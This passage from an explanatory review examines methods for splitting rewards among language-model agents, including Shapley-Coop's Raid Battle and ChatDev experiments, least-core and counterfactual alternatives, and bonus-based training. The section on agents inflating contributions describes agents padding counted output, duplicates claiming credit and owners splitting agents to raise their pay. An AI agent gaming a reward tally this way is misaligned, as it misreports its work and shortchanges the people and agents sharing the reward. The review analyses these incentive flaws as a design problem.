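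Hua and colleagues describe the last step correctly in their slides for NeurIPS 2025, the conference that accepted the paper. There they tell agents to average their marginal contributions "across all coalitions", meaning all possible groups. In the conference abstract, they describe the method more modestly as "Shapley-inspired reasoning" for estimating contributions.

The mistake matters when agents depend on each other, and these are the cases the method is meant for. It does no harm when contributions simply add up, as in the public goods game, because an agent then adds the same amount to every group.

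### Four heroes and a boss

Raid Battle is a longer test, in which four heroes have ten turns to defeat a powerful enemy, the boss. On each turn, a hero chooses one of three skills:

| Skill | Effect | Personal reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fireball | Takes roughly 100 to 150 health from the boss | 2 |
| Heal | Restores roughly 150 to 200 health to the most injured hero | 0.5 |
| Taunt | Makes the boss attack this hero next | 0.5 |

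If nobody taunts, the boss attacks the two weakest heroes. A team that wins also gets a joint reward of

100 × (share of heroes still alive) × (1 − turns used / 10).

A win in six turns with no deaths therefore brings 40 points. A win on the tenth turn brings nothing.

A hero gives up 1.5 points of personal reward each time it taunts instead of casting a fireball. If the heroes divide the joint reward equally, a win worth 40 points gives each hero 10, so a hero gains by taunting whenever this decides the game. The heroes' interests still conflict, but less than in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each hero wants someone to taunt but would prefer that another hero do it.

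In one sample negotiation, the first hero suggested that the fourth heal the second while the others attacked. The third hero proposed that the fourth taunt instead, which would protect the second hero and free it to attack too. The others agreed.

Hua and colleagues compared the full method with plain negotiation at three difficulty levels. The totals below are calculated from their appendix, which lists three games per level for each method.

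| Boss's health | Average damage, plain negotiation | Average damage, full method | Taunts in three games, plain negotiation | Taunts in three games, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,369 | 2,070 | 1 | 17 |
| 2,500 | 1,587 | 2,553 | 2 | 21 |
| 3,000 | 1,818 | 3,060 | 9 | 24 |

With plain negotiation, the heroes never did enough damage to win. With the full method, they did enough in eight of nine games and fell 76 points short in the ninth. Even with nine games per method, a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

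The cause is less clear because the full method changes the message format, the reasoning before each move and the payment afterwards together. Its prompts include instructions to estimate what the group could earn by cooperating and to consider the effect on other agents, which might be enough to make the agents taunt. The researchers would need to test a group with the same prompts but an equal split at the end to find out whether payment by contribution made the difference. In their account of Raid Battle, they also do not name the model that played the heroes.

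### How accurate were the shares?

Hua and colleagues also compared each hero's share of the reward with an "expected" share. Their appendix gives these figures for the full method and for reasoning during the task alone. The table shows the average error per hero in percentage points and adds the error of giving everyone 25%.

| Level | Reasoning during the task only | Full method | Equal split |
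|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.26 | 0.45 | 2.81 |
| 2 | 3.13 | 1.59 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 1.95 | 0.88 | 1.45 |

The full method was the most accurate at every level, but at level 2 it barely beat the equal split. Reasoning during the task, used alone, did worse than the equal split at levels 2 and 3. The expected shares were all between 22% and 30%, so the heroes contributed too equally for this to be a demanding test.

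The paper does not explain where the expected shares come from, but they can be reproduced from other figures in the appendix. In the first game at level 3, for example, the first hero did 996 points of damage and blocked 600 by taunting, for a total of 1,596, or 27.03% of the team's 5,904 points of damage, healing and blocked damage. Averaging each hero's percentage over the three games gives ten of the 12 expected shares to within 0.02 percentage points. The other two also match if 324 points of healing at level 2 belong to the fourth hero instead of the third, so the table probably contains an error.

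The benchmark is therefore a tally of points. It equals the Shapley value only if the heroes' contributions add up. They don't in this game, because a taunt that keeps another hero alive lets that hero cast more fireballs. Suppose one hero blocks 300 points of damage and another deals 600, and neither could have won alone. The hero who blocked gets one-third of the reward under the tally but half under the Shapley value.

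The agents also had a good idea of what the tally would include. The sample prompts are printed with guidance to divide the reward by damage, healing, damage absorbed by taunting, and leadership, and the benchmark tally includes all of these except leadership. The experiment shows that agents with this guidance could agree on shares close to those from a simple tally, which is useful, but it does not show that they can find Shapley values.

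Hua and colleagues report that the shares gradually approached the expected ones over three rounds of negotiation. Their figures, which come from one game, show an average error of about 2.5 points after each of the first two rounds and 0.5 after the third, so all of the improvement came in the last round.

### Paying a software team

The third test uses ChatDev, a simulated software company in which agents play a chief executive, a programmer, a code reviewer and other roles. The agents built two small programs, a body-mass-index calculator and a painting app, and then negotiated how to divide the reward. ChatDev assigns each agent its role and tasks in advance, so this experiment tests the division of reward and gives little evidence about cooperation.

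As a benchmark, Hua and colleagues counted each role's lines of code, approved decisions, documents and bug fixes. They gave each category a range of weights, such as 27% to 40% for code and 15% to 35% for decisions. In the calculator project, the chief technology officer made two of the six decisions and contributed nothing else that counted, so its benchmark is between 5.0% (2/6 × 15%) and 11.7% (2/6 × 35%).

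| Role | Calculator: benchmark | Calculator: share received | Painting app: benchmark | Painting app: share received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 7.5–17.5% | 15% | 4.3–10.0% | 5% |
| Counselor | 2.1–6.4% | 3% | 1.3–3.8% | 5% |
| Chief product officer | 5.4–14.4% | 20% | 5.9–16.3% | 20% |
| Chief technology officer | 5.0–11.7% | 25% | 8.6–20.0% | 10% |
| Programmer | 30.9–47.1% | 25% | 26.4–39.1% | 35% |
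| Reviewer | 11.1–17.9% | 12% | 15.6–25.9% | 25% |

The chief technology officer got 25% of the reward for the calculator, more than twice the top of its range. The programmer wrote 45 of the 52 lines of code and made half the bug fixes, but also got 25%. Five of the 12 shares were outside their ranges, although the ranges are wide. The researchers nevertheless conclude that the results show the method can allocate rewards fairly.

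The agents missed the ranges by an average of 4.1 percentage points per role for the calculator and 0.8 for the painting app. An equal split would have missed them by 5.3 and 4.9. The agents therefore did only slightly better than an equal split on the calculator and much better on the painting app, and two projects are too few to tell which result is typical.

The benchmark is debatable because it counts every decision equally, even though choosing the right technology may save weeks of work or make no difference. It is also another tally of output rather than a Shapley value, because it doesn't measure how the project would have turned out without a given contributor.

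In the negotiation over the painting app, the chief executive initially asked for 20%, the chief product officer for 25%, the chief technology officer for 15% and the programmer for 40%. These demands add up to 100% before the reviewer and the counselor get anything. The programmer argued, "Without me, no app exists." This may well be true, but other members of the team could make the same argument. The printed formula has the same flaw. If all six roles are essential, removing any one of them loses the app's whole value, so each can claim 100% of it and together they can claim 600%.

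### Too many groups to test

Calculating a Shapley value properly requires a score for every possible group, and each additional agent doubles the number of groups. Counting the empty group, four heroes can form 16 groups, six software roles can form 64, and twenty agents can form more than a million. Language models also give different answers from one run to the next, so one run per group isn't enough. Testing the 63 non-empty groups of software roles five times each would take 315 runs to divide the reward for a 52-line program.

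Removing one agent at a time and comparing the results takes less computation, with only one extra run per agent. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) uses this comparison to train teams of language models, because a shared reward can encourage some agents to free-ride. In training, the comparison shows whether each agent's work helped, so the credits don't have to add up to the total, but payments do. If two agents are both essential to a result worth 1 point, removing either one loses the whole point, so each would be owed 1. If either agent could have done the job alone, removing one loses nothing, so neither would be paid.

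Another option is a different standard of fairness that needs fewer tests. *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* (2026) considers how to pay creators, such as journalists and programmers, when a model uses their work to write an answer. It uses the least core, a division that minimizes the largest shortfall of any group. A group's shortfall is how much less it gets than it could earn by itself. In the earlier example where any two of three players can claim 1 point by majority vote, the least core gives each player 1/3, which leaves every pair 1/3 short. The paper's algorithms came close to the least core with orders of magnitude fewer model calls than alternative methods.

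### Groups that never existed

Researchers cannot observe what a team would have done without one of its members, even with unlimited runs. They have to simulate it, and the result depends on the method they use.

Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, propose a detailed procedure. Their example team has a planner, a database agent that retrieves data and an analyst that interprets it. An evaluator scores the team's answer from 0 to 1. To simulate a smaller team, a program replays the original conversation up to the missing agent's first message. The remaining agents then write new messages, while the missing agent either contributes nothing or is replaced by a standard model.

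Suppose the full team scores 0.9, the database agent and analyst score 0.6 without the planner, and any group that lacks the database agent or the analyst scores 0. The planner adds 0.3 if it joins last and nothing otherwise. It joins last in a third of the possible orders, so its Shapley value is 0.1. The other two get 0.4 each, and the three values add up to 0.9. Crediting each agent with the drop in score when only that agent is removed would give the planner 0.3 and the other two 0.9 each, a total of 2.1.

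Yang, Mallick and colleagues state that the agents' credits always add up to the team's score. This is true if absent agents contribute nothing, but not necessarily if standard models replace them. For example, if the real team scores 0.9 and a team of only standard models scores 0.5, the credits add up to 0.4, the difference between the two scores. Both methods are defensible, but the choice between them could greatly change an agent's pay.

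To train the agents, the researchers then divide each agent's credit among its messages. A judge model labels each message by whether it pushed in the same direction as the agent's overall contribution, in the opposite direction, or in neither. An agent that made the team worse gets negative credit, most of which goes to the messages labeled as contributing to the harm.

When the team fails completely, there is no reward to divide, so the procedure penalizes the first mistake and rewards later attempts to repair the damage. This avoids a problem in some training methods for single models, which treat every step after the first mistake as wrong. The proposal is purely theoretical, so there is no evidence yet that it trains better teams.

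### Agents that inflate their contributions

An agent paid by contribution has a reason to exaggerate what it did. In *Shapley-Coop*, each agent estimates its own contribution, and the others can only dispute the estimate. Measuring contribution by counting output gives agents a reason to produce more of whatever is counted. The chief product officer wrote four of the seven documents for the calculator, or 57%. If it had written seven more, however useless, its share would have risen to 11 of 14, or 79%.

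An agent that duplicates another's work can get half of the credit under the Shapley value. If either of two analysts could do the whole job, only the first to arrive adds anything, and each arrives first in half of the possible orders. Yang, Mallick and colleagues argue that the Shapley value discourages such padding because the duplicate gets almost no credit, but this is wrong when the two agents are interchangeable.

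This makes it possible to profit from copies. If the owner of one analyst adds a copy of it, the three interchangeable analysts get 1/3 each, and the owner's share rises from 1/2 to 2/3. But copying can also lower the total share. In the glove game, the owners of the two right gloves get 1/3 between them, while if there were only one right glove, its owner would get 1/2.

An owner can also gain by splitting one job into two. Suppose a planner and a programmer are both essential and each get half of the reward. If the planner's owner replaces it with two agents that each do half of the planning, all three agents are essential and each gets 1/3, so the owner now gets 2/3 for the same work. A payment system for agents from different companies would therefore have to track who owns each agent, just as a reputation system has to stop cheats from returning under a new name.

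### A bonus instead of a share

Rewarding agents by contribution is easier when the rewards don't have to divide a fixed amount. In *Everyone Contributes!*, Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026) train teams of language models with a reward that includes a bonus for good individual work. The agents take turns working on one answer, and the last agent's output is the team's answer. Depending on the version, each agent sees either only the previous agent's output or everything written so far.

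Let cᵢ be the score of agent i's own output, C the score of the final answer, B the score that the team must reach, and n the number of agents. Agent i's reward is

− its cost + (ρ/n) × C − (P if C is below B) + γ × (cᵢ/B) × C.

The first three terms form an ordinary public goods game with a target. They subtract the agent's own effort, for example its computing time, add a share of the final score, and subtract a penalty P if the team misses its target. The last term adds the bonus, which grows with both the agent's own score and the team's. ρ sets the size of the shared reward, and γ sets the size of the bonus. Without the bonus, everybody doing nothing can be an equilibrium.

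In an invented example with three agents, let B be 0.8, ρ be 1 and γ be 0.4. The agents' scores are 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, so the final score is 1.0. Each agent gets an equal share of a third of a point, plus a bonus of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 respectively. Together they receive 2.2 points, before costs, for an answer that scores 1.0. A developer can create as many training points as it likes, but a group of users dividing real money would need someone to pay for the bonuses.

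Liang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the game has exactly one subgame perfect equilibrium, in which every agent makes an effort. One condition is that a language model always produces some answer, so its contribution can never be zero. Another is that how much work an agent does depends on the quality of its own output. This leaves out copying, since an agent can repeat the previous agent's good answer and get the same score with hardly any work. The bonus rewards the quality of an agent's output, which can be very different from what the agent added.

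In tests of programming, mathematics, general knowledge and summarizing, the trained teams did better than single models and other methods of cooperation. In some tasks, agents did better when they were not shown everything written so far. One developer sets every agent's reward in these teams, so the results provide little evidence about agents that already have goals of their own.

### Shares that come out of bargaining

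Selfish agents may also end up with shares resembling their Shapley values without being told to. Bachrach, Everett and colleagues studied this in *Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), before language models could negotiate, using programs that learn from rewards by trial and error.

In the main game, each agent has a weight, and a team needs a certain total weight to earn 1 point. One agent proposes a team and how to split the point. If everyone in the proposed team accepts, the game ends. Otherwise, the program picks another proposer at random. In a second game, agents move around a grid and form a team by standing in the same area. Each agent states the share it wants.

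Weights can be a misleading guide to bargaining power. Bachrach and colleagues give the example of a 100-seat parliament in which two parties have 49 seats each, a third has 2, and a government needs 50. Any two parties can form a government, so the smallest is as useful a partner as the others, and all three have a Shapley value of 1/3.

The trained agents' rewards were close to their Shapley values in both games, and the agents did better than hand-written programs based on game theory. Each agent was trying only to increase its own reward, so this pattern must have come from their bargaining positions. But the pattern holds on average, and rewards in a single game can be far from the Shapley values. In the parliament example, two parties might share the point equally and leave the third with nothing. Each party would average 1/3 over many games, but a user whose agent negotiates only once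 could get nothing.

The rules of bargaining also affect whether agents receive their Shapley values. Economists had long cited a model of a company negotiating wages with several workers as proof that such negotiations end at Shapley values. *Intra Firm Bargaining and Shapley Values* shows that they do not under the model's own rules, and proposes a different order of negotiation that does lead to Shapley values under some mild conditions. Agents that negotiate after a task, as in *Shapley-Coop*, therefore cannot count on bargaining to correct a wrong estimate of what each one contributed.
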